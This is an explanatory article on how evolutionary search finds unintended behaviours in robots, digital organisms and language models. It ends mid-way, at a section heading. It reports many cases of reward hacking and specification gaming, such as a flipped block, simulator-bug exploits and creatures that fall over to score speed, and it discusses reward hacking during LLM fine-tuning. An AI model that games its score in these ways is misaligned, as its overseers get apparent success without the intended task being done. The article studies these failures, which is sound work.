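# Using evolutionary search to discover unintended behaviours in artificial agents

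## What evolutionary search over controllers is, and what counts as unintended behaviour

Evolutionary search designs things by variation and selection. A computer scores each design in a population of candidates, replaces the poor ones with altered copies of the good ones, and repeats. Alan Turing suggested in the 1950s that such a process might produce intelligent machines too difficult for a person to design, and researchers began to apply it to autonomous robots in the early 1990s. Engineers also use it to design lenses, schedules and computer programs. In a robot or other artificial agent, the search often evolves the controller, the part that turns what the agent senses into what it does. A controller can be a neural network, an electronic circuit or a program.

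Researchers who use evolutionary search have long traded stories about agents that did something nobody had asked for. Some of the results were useless, some exposed bugs, and some were better than anything the researchers had planned. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected some of these stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* and compared the experience to tales in which a genie grants a wish exactly as worded.

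### The loop, with one robot

For example, a designer might want a small two-wheeled robot to drive to a lamp. The robot has a motor for each wheel and a light sensor on each side. Its controller consists of four numbers, called weights (a, b, c and d), and each weight sets how strongly one sensor drives one motor. If the left and right sensors read L and R, the left motor runs at a × L + b × R and the right motor at c × L + d × R. When the right wheel turns faster than the left, the robot veers left. The search repeats six steps.

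1. Encode: the designer decides on a genome, the encoded description of a candidate that the search can alter. Here it is the list (a, b, c, d), with whole numbers from −8 to 7.
2. Build: a program turns each genome into a working controller, in this case by loading the four numbers into the robot.
3. Run: the robot starts 100 cm from the lamp and drives for twenty seconds.
4. Score: the fitness function, the automatic score that decides which candidates stay, gives 100 minus the final distance from the lamp in centimetres.
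5. Select: the two highest scorers stay and the other two go.
6. Vary: altered copies of the survivors fill the empty places. Mutation changes a weight at random, and recombination takes some weights from one parent and the rest from another.

All the numbers in the following table are invented. The lamp is ahead of the robot and slightly to its left, so L starts at 6 and R starts at 4.

| Candidate | Genome (a, b, c, d) | Left wheel | Right wheel | What the robot does | Score |
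|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1, 2, 4) | 34 | 28 | veers right, away from the lamp | −10 |
| B | (1, 4, 5, 0) | 22 | 30 | veers left, towards the lamp | 55 |
| C | (−3, −2, −1, −4) | −26 | −22 | reverses away | −35 |
| D | (2, 3, 3, 2) | 24 | 26 | drifts gently left | 30 |
| E, child of B | (0, 4, 5, 0) | 16 | 30 | turns left more sharply | 70 |
| F, child of D and B | (2, 3, 5, −6) | 24 | 6 | turns right, away from the lamp | −15 |

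Selection removes A and C. E is a copy of B in which a mutation has changed the first weight from 1 to 0. F takes its first two weights from D and its last two from B, but a mutation then lowers its final weight from 0 to −6. This ruins F's performance, so the next round of selection will remove it. The average score still rises from 10 to 35 in one generation, and the best score rises from 55 to 70.

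An agent's behaviour is what it does during the run, which here means the robot's whole path, including its turns and stops. The loop reduces this to a single number, so nobody had to watch any of these robots drive. A robot that drives straight to the lamp gets the same score as one that wobbles there in reverse if they finish in the same place.

The score also depends on the evaluator, which is everything besides the controller that helps produce it: the robot or its simulation, the floor, the lamp, the timer, the measuring device and the code that does the subtraction. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) built real robots much like the one above, with four weights in the same range and therefore 16⁴, or 65,536, possible controllers. Their controller received less information, with one bit for whether the left sensor detected more light and a constant input of 1.

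Watson and colleagues evolved robot controllers without a central computer. Eight robots drove around a pen with a lamp in the middle, and each kept an energy figure that rose whenever it reached the lamp. A robot with high energy broadcast its controller's weights more often, one at a time and sometimes altered by 1, while a robot with low energy was more likely to accept a weight it received. The energy figure did not reset when a new weight arrived, so a controller inherited part of its score from whatever had run on that robot before. Watson and colleagues accepted this because offspring usually resemble their parents. Two built-in routines, one for moving away after a visit to the lamp and one for getting unstuck, were not part of the evolving controller. Even this small experiment had an evaluator with several parts. Some of the evolved robots reached the light by looping or driving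 in reverse.

Most neural networks today are instead trained by gradient, which means using calculus to work out how a small increase in each weight would change the score, then adjusting all the weights slightly to improve it. This requires a smooth mathematical function from the weights to the score, or at least a usable estimate of one. Evolutionary search needs only the final score, so a researcher can apply it to a physical chip, an old video game or a suite of software tests without having a mathematical model of any of them. But the less the researcher understands about the system producing the score, the harder it is to foresee what will score well.

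### Unintended by whom

An unintended behaviour is one that the designer neither asked for nor foresaw, whether it turns out to be harmful, useless or welcome. Whether a behaviour meets this definition depends on a person's expectations, so it can't be determined by inspecting the four weights. A robot that backs into the light surprises a designer who expected it to drive forwards, but not her colleague who saw the same thing last year. Lehman and colleagues likewise define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, wherever those expectations came from, and treat it as part of the experimenter's subjective experience.

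People can write every line of an algorithm and still be unable to foresee its output. For many programs, the only way to learn the outcome is to run them, which is a standard result in theoretical computer science. Once someone has explained the trick, it looks obvious, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the researchers were careless.

Such surprises have different causes, and what a researcher should do next depends on the cause. One cause can be a fitness function that measures the wrong thing. If a designer wants a robot to explore its pen but scores it by how far its wheels have rolled, a robot that drives in a tight circle for twenty seconds will score as well as one that explores. The measurement is accurate and the code has no bugs, but the designer specified something other than what she wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example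 from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and which need not involve evolution. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, but the agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

Sometimes the formula correctly describes what the designer wants, but the evaluator measures it incorrectly. For example, an overhead camera might measure the robot's distance to the lamp, using software that reports zero whenever the robot is out of view. A robot that drives under a shelf would then get a perfect score, however far it is from the lamp.

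The circling robot and the hidden robot both found a loophole, a way to score highly without doing what the designer wanted. This is called reward hacking or specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues would not separate bad formulas too sharply from buggy evaluators. They describe a simulated walker that exploited a simulator bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. In their view, the underlying fault was a false assumption about the simulator's physics, and such assumptions are part of how a designer specifies a task. That seems right about where the mistake began, but the distinction still helps anyone repairing the experiment decide whether to rewrite the formula or debug the simulator.

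Sometimes the formula and the evaluator both work, and the search finds a solution that does what the designer wanted in a way she had not considered or had thought impossible. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, which surprised expert players and proved pivotal. They place the two on one spectrum and acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell a desirable novel solution from an undesirable one. In practice, one can show the designer the behaviour and ask whether she would keep it, which again uses her intentions as the standard.

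### The organism that counted its steps

A well-documented example of a valid but unforeseen solution comes from Avida, a software platform whose candidates are digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors inside a simulated computer. Avida needs no explicit selection step because each new organism overwrites another, so programs that copy themselves sooner leave more descendants. Experimenters steer the population by giving extra speed to organisms that perform some task.

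Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, rewarded organisms for following a trail. Each organism had its own grid with a winding line of food cells. A sensing instruction reported what was in the organism's current cell: plain food, a cue to turn right, a cue to turn left, or nothing. An organism's score was the number of different trail cells it visited minus the number of steps it took onto empty cells, and its bonus doubled with each point. There were four trails, two with only right turns and two with only left turns, and each organism met just one in its lifetime. The experimenters were studying the evolution of memory and had no particular interest in navigation.

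An organism could sense only its current cell, so it could not detect the end of the trail without stepping past it. Grabowski and colleagues therefore thought the best possible result was a single step off the end, which carried a small penalty. Organisms in other populations did this, but in one of the 50 populations, an organism completed the right-turn trails with no penalty.

They traced the organism's program instruction by instruction. A loop of 16 instructions moved the organism forward and added 1 to a counter with every step. The counter began at 1, and the loop ended when the counter reached 128, after 127 steps. The organism then turned round and went back along the trail, where extra steps carried no penalty. The limit was 128 by accident. It came from an instruction in the loop that reads its own position in the genome. After some 9,600 generations, a mutation inserted an instruction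 earlier in the program, which moved this one to position 128. The two right-turn trails, 132 and 133 cells long, happened to have 127 steps left after the third turn.

Lehman and colleagues write that the organism stops exactly at the trail's end and earns a perfect score. In the original account, the organism turned back instead of stopping, and did so only on right-turn trails; on left-turn trails it took the usual step off the end. When the experimenters lengthened familiar trails, it followed the left-turn trail successfully but turned round before reaching the new end of the right-turn trail. On an unfamiliar right-turn trail, it went the whole way but never left the counting loop, and so failed to reproduce. On an unfamiliar left-turn trail, it took the first turning in the wrong direction and soon stopped.

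The step counter counts as a valid solution because the experimenters rewarded staying on the trail, and the organism did so. But it relied on a regularity that nobody had deliberately put in the trails. If the aim had been an organism that could follow any trail to its end, the same 16 instructions would have exploited a loophole.

### What a collection of anecdotes can show

The step counter is one of 32 anecdotes in the main archive of such cases, a collection by Lehman and colleagues that came out as a preprint in 2018 and in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020 (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020). The organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and picked what they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. They made the contributors co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. They sorted the stories under four headings. Three of these correspond to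 the causes set out above: misspecified fitness functions, "unintended debugging" of software or hardware, and results that exceeded expectations. The fourth, convergence with biology, groups cases by their likeness to nature, whatever the reason for the surprise.

Before this collection, most of the stories had circulated by word of mouth. Researchers would fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish the run that worked. The collection draws on the work of more than 50 researchers, on subjects as varied as robots, lens design, program repair, video games and self-copying programs. This range is good evidence that the phenomenon is widespread and not the result of one careless laboratory or one bad simulator.

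How often evolutionary search produces unintended behaviour is unknown, because nobody counted the runs that went as planned. The call asked for surprises, so people who had none had little reason to answer, and the organisers then chose among the replies. The ratio of 32 to 90 reflects that selection and doesn't measure how often runs produce surprises. Published papers have the opposite bias, because researchers tend to report only the final, successful experiment. It is therefore unclear whether someone who read both the replies and the papers would overestimate or underestimate the frequency. Lehman and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between intended and actual selection is probably the most common source of surprise, but this is their judgement as experienced practitioners, and they propose a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised.

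The list kept by Krakovna and colleagues, which had about 60 examples in April 2020, has the same weakness. It also draws on earlier lists, so some of its entries are not new evidence. Calculating a rate requires a known number of runs. The step-counter experiment had one, but its rate of 1 in 50 is for one behaviour on one set of trails.

In all of these evolutionary cases the candidates evolved, and the researchers examined the results. They learned as much about the evaluator as about any agent, since a loophole shows what the score really rewards. The search can also hold the agent fixed and evolve test scenarios, meaning the starting conditions, inputs or events under which the agent has to perform. Each genome then encodes a scenario, and the fitness function favours those in which the agent does badly. With the lamp robot, one would freeze candidate E and evolve starting positions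 until it missed the lamp, though other controllers might not fail from the same positions. Part of this idea goes back to a 1997 experiment, recounted by Lehman and colleagues, in which Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft and instead found a bug in his simulator.

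## How selection finds a loophole and spreads it

Feldt's search found a bug in his simulator, although finding bugs was not its goal. Candidates that exploited the bug got excellent scores, and selection favoured them because it has no foresight and acts only on scores. A human engineer who found the same trick would recognise it as a trick and discard it.

Evolutionary search can find a loophole without a cunning agent. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, uses the example of an office robot that earns a point for every mess it cleans, and so can earn more by making messes. Suppose that one clumsy variant bumps into a bin and then sweeps up what falls out. It scores a point more than its siblings, so it leaves more copies. Some of those copies hit the bin harder and score even more. After enough generations, the robots tip over every bin in the office, through a series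 of lucky accidents that no robot planned. Lehman writes that nearly everyone who works with evolutionary search has seen something similar.

### How long a loophole takes to turn up

Suppose each new candidate has the same small probability u of containing a certain loophole. The chance that one candidate lacks it is 1 − u, and the chance that n candidates all lack it is (1 − u)^n. So the chance that the search encounters the loophole at least once in n evaluations is 1 − (1 − u)^n.

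If each evaluation has a one-in-a-million chance, u, of finding a particular loophole, the chance of finding it at least once is about 10% after 100,000 evaluations, 63% after a million and 95% after three million. A population of 1,000 reaches a million evaluations in 1,000 generations, which is ordinary with a fast simulator. A designer who tests twenty controllers by hand has about one chance in 50,000 of finding the same loophole. Evaluators also tend to have more than one loophole. With fifty separate loopholes, each with the same one-in-a-million chance, the chance of finding at least one within 100,000 evaluations rises from 10% to over 99%.

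The formula assumes independent trials, as if the computer drew every candidate afresh. In a real run, children inherit most of their genome from parents that selection has already favoured, which can change the answer greatly. Take a loophole that needs two changes to the genome, each with a probability of one in a thousand per birth. Both occur together only once in a million births. But if the first change raises the score by itself, it turns up after about 1,000 births and spreads through the population, and from then on nearly every child is only one change away. For a population of 1,000, the whole sequence takes roughly 15,000 evaluations instead of a million, most of them while the first change is spreading. The step-counting organism in Avida depended on such a stepping stone, because the late insertion that set its limit to 128 would have been useless in a program without a counting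 loop.

Inheritance can also make a loophole harder to reach. If the first change towards it lowers the score, selection keeps removing that change, and the population keeps sampling genomes close to those that already work. A million more evaluations may then test few new genomes. The formula gives a sense of scale but is unsuitable for forecasting a particular run.

### How one copy takes over

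Many evolutionary searches choose parents by tournament. To fill each place in the next generation, the computer draws two candidates at random and copies the one with the higher score. If the best-scoring type makes up a share p of the population, a tournament fails to copy it only when both draws miss it, which happens with probability (1 − p)². Its expected share in the next generation is therefore 1 − (1 − p)². While the type is rare, its expected share nearly doubles each generation.

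If one candidate in a population of 1,000 finds a loophole that gives it the highest score, and copying is exact, its descendants spread through the population.

| Generation | 0 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the loophole | 0.1% | 3% | 12% | 40% | 64% | 87% | 98% | 99.97% |

For the first five generations, a researcher who watches a handful of randomly chosen candidates will probably see nothing odd. By the eleventh, nearly nine in ten candidates have the loophole. Soon afterwards the lineages without it have died out, and they can be recovered only if somebody saved earlier generations. The number of generations this takes is called the takeover time, which David Goldberg and Kalyanmoy Deb analysed in 1991. For tournaments of two in a population of N, it is about log₂(N × ln N) generations, which is 13 for a thousand candidates and 24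 for a million.

Lo and Zhao (2026) prove in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that selection alone can take arbitrarily long when the best type starts out rare. The same is true in principle in the tournament calculation, but halving the starting share adds only one generation. In Lo and Zhao's model, each lineage grows in proportion to its success, so a slight advantage spreads slowly. Winning a tournament depends only on which score is higher, so a loophole worth one extra point takes over as quickly as one worth a million.

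Two things can stop a loophole from taking over the population. First, the figures in the table are averages, and a single copy may be unlucky. In a population of 1,000, there is a 13.5% chance that no tournament draws it and it is lost, unless the search always keeps its best candidate, as many do. Second, copying is rarely exact. If mutation breaks the loophole in a fraction m of copies, its share settles at 2 − 1/(1 − m) instead of approaching 100%. That is 89% when a tenth of the copies break and 57% when three tenths do. When half or more break, the loophole dies out however well it scores, because a rare type can at most double in each generation and needs more than half of its copies to work.

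This arithmetic doesn't account for whether the designer would approve, so a welcome surprise spreads by the same equation as a loophole, and a larger search finds both sooner. Lo and Zhao prove a version of this for agents that generate several variants of themselves and keep the one their evaluator rates highest. If the evaluator has the wrong target, extra variants only speed up convergence on the wrong behaviour, while measured performance keeps improving. The theorem covers a simplified population choosing between two actions, and they don't test it on real agents. In the model, natural selection acting on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly, but an ordinary evolutionary run has no such second round of selection.

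### Why the robots drove in loops

Random variation produces some behaviours much more often than others. A behaviour has a larger u if many different genomes produce it, because variation then finds it more often. The light-seeking robots of Watson and colleagues are the standard example, although the evidence that they show this effect is weaker than later retellings suggest.

The task of reaching the lamp had a textbook solution. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had described simple vehicles that steer towards whichever side is brighter. Watson and colleagues hand-tuned a controller on this principle, and the robot moved towards the lamp in alternating left and right curves. They then let the eight robots evolve, starting with every weight at zero, so none of them moved at first. Within twenty minutes the population was reaching the lamp about four times a minute, and by the end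 of the 140-minute runs it had overtaken the hand-tuned controller. The lead was not secure, as a statistical test on six runs of each put the probability that evolution had done better at 0.935.

The evolved robots seldom swaggered. In many runs the population converged on looping, in which a robot always turns the same way but tightens or widens its circle according to the light. Other robots used a "back-stitch", reversing along a short arc to correct their heading, and a few travelled backwards the whole way.

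Watson and colleagues offered several reasons for the looping but tested none of them. Looping might take up more of the search space than other behaviours, survive mutation better, or simply work better. The robots read their light sensors infrequently, so a fast swaggering robot travelled too far before it detected that the lamp was now on its other side, and the hand-tuned version had to run below top speed. Looping robots could go faster. They may also have coped better with walls, collisions and small differences between robots. In their 2018 collection, Lehman and colleagues, who include Watson, present much of this as established. They report that analysis showed that the spinning region of the search space was "extremely large" and the textbook region tiny, but they give no figures.

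The controller has only 65,536 possible genomes, few enough to check them all. Its light input is a single bit, so each robot has only two pairs of wheel speeds, one for when the left sensor is brighter and one for when it isn't. In 6,580 genomes (10%), the robot shows textbook steering, turning left when the left side is brighter and right when it isn't. In about seven times as many, 45,800 (70%), it turns the same way in both cases and so moves in loops.

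This supports the size hypothesis, but the count covers only turning directions, not success at reaching the lamp. Many of the 45,800 would circle without reaching it, because the circle has to widen at the right moment, and some of the 6,580 would drive backwards. The starting point also mattered, because a robot that starts from four zeros needs only a single change of 1 to turn one way all the time, but at least three such changes to steer to both sides.

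A large region also helps a behaviour to survive copying. If a looping robot's right wheel is faster than its left by 6 units in one case and by 2 in the other, any single change of 1 leaves it turning the same way. Textbook steering, as Lehman and colleagues describe it, depends on a delicate balance between slightly clockwise and slightly anticlockwise turns. If the wheels differ by only 1 unit each way, one mutation can eliminate a turn. Looping therefore has the smaller m in the takeover equation. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the outcome came from this and how much from looping being the faster way to the lamp. One could separate the two effects by starting a population with equal numbers of loopers and swaggerers and seeing which type won.

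Looping is a valid solution, but loopholes are also easier for evolution to find when more genomes produce them. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than doing what the designer wanted. For example, the robot that hid from its overhead camera needed both sensors and both wheels to work together to reach the lamp as intended. It may only have needed to keep moving to disappear under a shelf, and many genomes produce that behaviour.

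### Whether averaging over copies prevents reward hacking

Unlike the searches described so far, evolution strategies, a family of methods that goes back to the 1970s, do not keep individual winners. The version that researchers now use on neural networks starts from one set of weights, θ, makes a number of copies with a little random noise added to every weight, and scores them. It then moves θ towards the copies that did well and away from those that did badly, discards all the copies, and repeats. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes this as maximising the expected reward R(θ + σε), where ε is the random noise and σ sets its size. The method therefore raises the average score of the weights around θ.

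An evolution strategy favours candidates whose noisy copies score well on average, which should count against fragile exploits. Suppose that a controller that does the task as intended scores 70, and its noisy copies also score about 70. An exploit scores 100, but only one in twenty of its noisy copies still triggers it and the rest score nothing. A search that keeps its best candidate unaltered will keep the exploit and return it at the end, whereas an evolution strategy compares an average of 70 with an average of 5. But an exploit that works in every noisy copy still averages 100 and wins. A fragile exploit can also win if its score is high enough, since 10,000 points in one copy out of twenty gives an average of 500. Researchers usually convert raw scores to ranks or standardise them, which limits the influence of any single copy but does not remove it. An evolution strategy found the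 best-known exploit in the Atari game Q*bert, so the method does not rule out exploits.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) claim in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that this advantage holds for large language models. They used evolution strategies to further train existing models with billions of weights, and found less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning. The abstract lists this among the method's general strengths, but the evidence comes from one model with about seven billion weights and one task, which was to give short answers.

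The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. Training used two questions, one about the sum 3 + 5 and the other about whether penguins can fly if all birds can, and testing used eight more. The comparison method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to the same question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour. Qiu and colleagues tried it with no penalty and with ten penalty strengths from 0.01 to 1, and ran each setting four times. With no penalty or the weakest one, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Stronger penalties stopped this. Evolution strategies, run without a penalty at three noise levels, never produced such strings and earned about as much reward.

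Twelve clean runs are encouraging but not many. If evolution strategies hacked the reward in one run out of five, twelve clean runs in a row would still happen about 7% of the time. The loophole also scored no higher than the intended behaviour, because the reward ignored content. Any single character was a perfect answer to 3 + 5, so a stray symbol scored the same as the correct "8". The experiment shows that one method produced nonsense while the other still produced words, but it doesn't show that evolution strategies would avoid a loophole that scored higher than the intended behaviour. Avoiding such a loophole is harder, and most of the loopholes in the collection by Lehman and colleagues are of this kind.

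Qiu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is the averaging argument, that a hacked solution usually has few good solutions around it. They cite a 2018 experiment on a much smaller network, in which evolution strategies produced solutions that tolerated noise in their weights better than another method's did. The second is that reinforcement learning has many chances to hit on a hack in a long answer, because it makes a random choice at every token (a word or part of a word). If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance, an answer of 100 tokens would contain a hack almost 10% of the time, by the same formula as before. Evolution strategies draw their noise once per copy, and the copy then always writes its most probable token. Qiu and colleagues say that direct evidence for their account of the mechanism is still missing.

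*Evolution Strategies at Scale* appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026, and its abstract still claims "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking". As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication or rebuttal of the reward-hacking result. Follow-up work has mostly pursued other questions. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticises the original study for relying largely on one dataset and for not thoroughly examining how the model degrades as training continues. Cognizant, the company behind the original work, announced in *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) that it had fixed the forgetting, but so far this is only the company's own account. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained with evolution strategies solve more problems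 than GRPO-trained ones when allowed several attempts, but this measures correct answers, not hacks. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) does compare an evolutionary search with reinforcement learning at finding regulatory loopholes, but that search evolves written strategies without changing the model's weights.

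## How the choice of fitness function shapes what evolves

Selection copies whatever scores well, so a designer steers an evolutionary search mainly through the formula for the score. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, used a formula short enough to take apart. They wanted a small wheeled robot to drive around a corridor without hitting the walls, and they evolved its neural network on the real robot, with no simulator. At every step the robot earned

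V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. V is the average speed of the two wheels, regardless of direction. Δv is the difference between the wheels' speeds, taking direction into account, so it is 0 when the robot drives straight and 1 when the wheels turn at full speed in opposite directions. i is the highest reading from the robot's proximity sensors, and it approaches 1 when the robot touches a wall. Each robot was tested for 80 steps, about 24 seconds, and its score was the average over those steps. The square root heavily penalises even slight turns. A Δv of 0.04 lowers the score for that step by 20%, whereas without the root it would lower it by 4%.

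Each term rules out one useless behaviour. The table below applies the full formula and three shortened versions to four behaviours, with invented readings.

| Behaviour | V, Δv, i | Full formula | Without V | Without (1 − √Δv) | Without (1 − i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful driving | 0.6, 0.01, 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Standing still in the open | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
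| Spinning on the spot | 1, 1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Pressing against a wall | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Careful driving scores best only when all three terms of the fitness function are present. Without V, the best robot never moves, because it then never turns or approaches anything. Without the middle term, spinning at full speed scores higher than driving. Without the proximity term, a robot can get a perfect score by driving straight into a wall and continuing to push, as long as its wheels slip rather than stall, because V measures wheel speed, not how far the robot travels.

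Some of these behaviours appeared in the real experiment. Most robots in the early generations spun on the spot. The best ones crept forward in a straight line at about 2 mm per second, though their top speed was 80 mm per second. Their V was therefore about 0.025, which gave them very low fitness, but a robot spinning at full speed has a fitness of zero. By about the 50th generation, the best robots were driving smooth laps of the corridor without touching the walls.

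Even this detailed formula did not fully determine how the robots behaved. It always gives a higher score for more speed, yet the best robots settled at 48 mm per second in open stretches, and went no faster when Floreano and Mondada continued the evolution to the 200th generation. The controller got new sensor readings only every 300 milliseconds, in which time a robot at top speed travels 24 mm. Parts of the corridor were only 80 mm wide and the robot was 55 mm across, so a faster robot would often have hit a wall before detecting it. The formula also gives the same score for driving in either direction, but the robot had six proximity sensors on one side and two on the other, and in every run the population came to drive with the six in front. Robots that went the other way got stuck in corners they could not detect, and their lineages soon died out.

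### A charging area with no term in the formula

In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), Floreano and Mondada removed the middle term, which left V × (1 − i). They pointed out that a robot could now score reasonably well by spinning far from the walls. They also built a new arena, 40 by 45 cm, with a tower of lamps in one corner and a patch of black floor beneath it. The robot had a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, about 20 seconds, and refilled instantly whenever the robot crossed the black patch. New sensors measured the light, the floor colour and the battery level. A robot's life ended when its battery ran out or after 150 steps, and it earned no points while it was on the patch.

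The formula has no term for the charging area, but a robot could score higher by going there. Floreano and Mondada divided each robot's total points by 150, however many steps it had lasted. A robot that only spun would stop after 50 steps, so it could score at most 50/150, or a third. A robot that recharged twice could earn points for nearly all of the 150 steps, and Floreano and Mondada estimated that the highest score achievable in practice was 0.7.

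After ten days and 240 generations, the best robot drove backwards most of the time and crossed the arena in long, nearly straight runs, although the fitness function no longer rewarded driving straight. It kept away from the black patch while its battery was full and returned when about a tenth of the charge was left, less than two seconds before it would have stopped.

Floreano and Mondada took this as evidence that complex behaviour can emerge from a simple score. It can, but their setup also encouraged recharging. They had placed the charger, put a light above it, given the robot the sensors to find it and made survival worth up to three times as many points. Although they did not include recharging in the formula, they ran the experiment to see whether it would appear, so the behaviour was hardly unforeseen.

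### How much the designer builds in

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveyed the scores that researchers had used to evolve robot controllers and sorted them into seven classes by how much the designer must already know about the solution. The examples in this table apply those classes to the robot that should drive to a lamp.

| Class | What could earn points | Knowledge built in |
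|---|---|---|
| Training data | matching the wheel speeds of a person who steers the robot to the lamp | very high |
| Behavioural | turning towards the brighter side and staying in motion | high |
| Functional incremental | moving at all, and in later generations approaching the lamp | moderate to high |
| Tailored | reaching the lamp, with extra points for facing it on the way | moderate |
| Environmental incremental | reaching the lamp, at first in an empty pen and later among walls | moderate |
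| Competitive | reaching the lamp while rival robots get in the way | very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | reaching the lamp by any means | very low |

A behavioural score measures how the robot acts, and an aggregate score measures only what it has achieved. Nelson and colleagues would call the score of 100 minus the distance from the lamp tailored, even though it seems to measure only achievement, because it is based on the assumption that closer is better. That assumption is false in a pen where the only route to the lamp first leads away from it.

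The more a designer builds into the fitness function, the more she restricts the search to solutions she has already imagined. Suppose she wants a robot to avoid obstacles and rewards it for turning when its front sensors detect something. Nelson and colleagues observe that such a robot evolves to turn when its front sensors fire, rather than to avoid obstacles. It will avoid obstacles only if she was right that turning has that effect. In their view, evolution under such a fitness function mostly optimises a strategy that a person has designed.

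An aggregate score leaves the method open but may give the search nothing to climb. For example, suppose a robot must find an object and carry it to a nest, and a random controller has a 1 in 10,000 chance of managing this. In a population of 100, the chance that anyone scores in the first generation is about 1%. Otherwise every candidate gets zero and selection picks parents at random. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem. (Some of them respond by dropping the task score altogether and rewarding new behaviour instead.)

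Nelson and colleagues favour sparse scores in the long run. They cite four examples of the most complex evolved behaviours they knew of, each combining three or four simpler ones. In three of these, the score was designed with relatively little knowledge of the solution. This evidence is weak. They acknowledge that most failed attempts probably went unpublished, so nobody can tell how often sparse scores failed to produce any initial progress. As a compromise, they suggest using a tailored score until the robots can do the task badly, then scoring only success or failure while the robots compete with each other.

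The classes are also a poor guide to how surprising a result will be. Nelson and colleagues put both of Floreano and Mondada's formulas in the behavioural class, which has a high degree of built-in knowledge, yet one of them led to a robot that managed its own battery. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that designers also build in knowledge through sensors, training environments and starting conditions, which the ranking leaves out.

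### Simple measures that failed

The best-known case of a score that measures the wrong thing involves the simulated creatures in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994). Their bodies were made of connected blocks, and the search evolved body and controller together. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims scored walking by a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for clever limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and moved by falling over. Some turned somersaults to get further.

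Selecting for average speed favours height because a taller body moves further when it falls. An upright column of height h has its centre of mass at h/2, so when it topples over its foot and lies flat, its centre of mass has moved sideways by h/2. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of h/20, or 5 cm per second for a one-metre column and 20 cm per second for a four-metre one. The taller column falls in only a few seconds, well within the time limit. Any mutation that makes a creature taller therefore raises its score at once, with no control needed, while a walker has to coordinate several joints before it can move forward.

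Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature fall and settle before he began to measure. Creatures could then no longer earn points from the energy stored in an upright body, and he did not need to change the score itself.

Peter Krcah was less lucky when he bred similar creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall towers that stood still and scored well because their centre of gravity was already high. He then scored creatures by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground, so a motionless tower earned nothing. Some creatures then scored almost ten times better than before, and Krcah had to watch them to find out that they were not jumping. Each was a long pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground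 and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

The repair dealt with the towers but still rewarded height, because a pole one metre long can lift its foot nearly a metre by turning upside down. The weakness was that Krcah fixed in advance which block to measure. If the score had used whichever block was lowest at each moment, a somersaulting pole would have scored nothing while any part of it touched the ground. A creature that exploited a physics-engine bug to get airborne would still have scored well.

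A fitness function can also fail by omitting a constraint. Christian Gagné and colleagues used evolutionary search to design a system of lenses. Earlier work with another method had identified two families of designs as probably the best possible. The evolved design beat them by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had set a limit on thickness, presumably because no lens designer would propose such a thick lens. Lehman and colleagues conclude that scores often omit knowledge that experts hold without stating it, and experts would find the omission hard to notice because they would never consider the designs it allows.

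Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune used a fitness function that was correct and complete, but still did not get the behaviour they wanted. They were studying why neural networks forget old knowledge when they learn something new. Their simulated agents encountered a series of objects, and received a reward for eating food and a punishment for eating poison. The researchers reshuffled which objects were poisonous every generation, so that each agent would have to learn this during its life. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, including which object was in front of them.

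The objects always alternated between food and poison, so a network could keep choosing correctly by predicting the opposite of whatever it had last experienced, without learning anything about the objects. The trick stopped working when the researchers randomised the order, because the same rule was then right only about half the time. Changing how the networks were scored would not have helped, because the loophole was in the sequence of objects, much as the step-counting organism in Avida depended on the lengths of its trails.

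### Who gets copied

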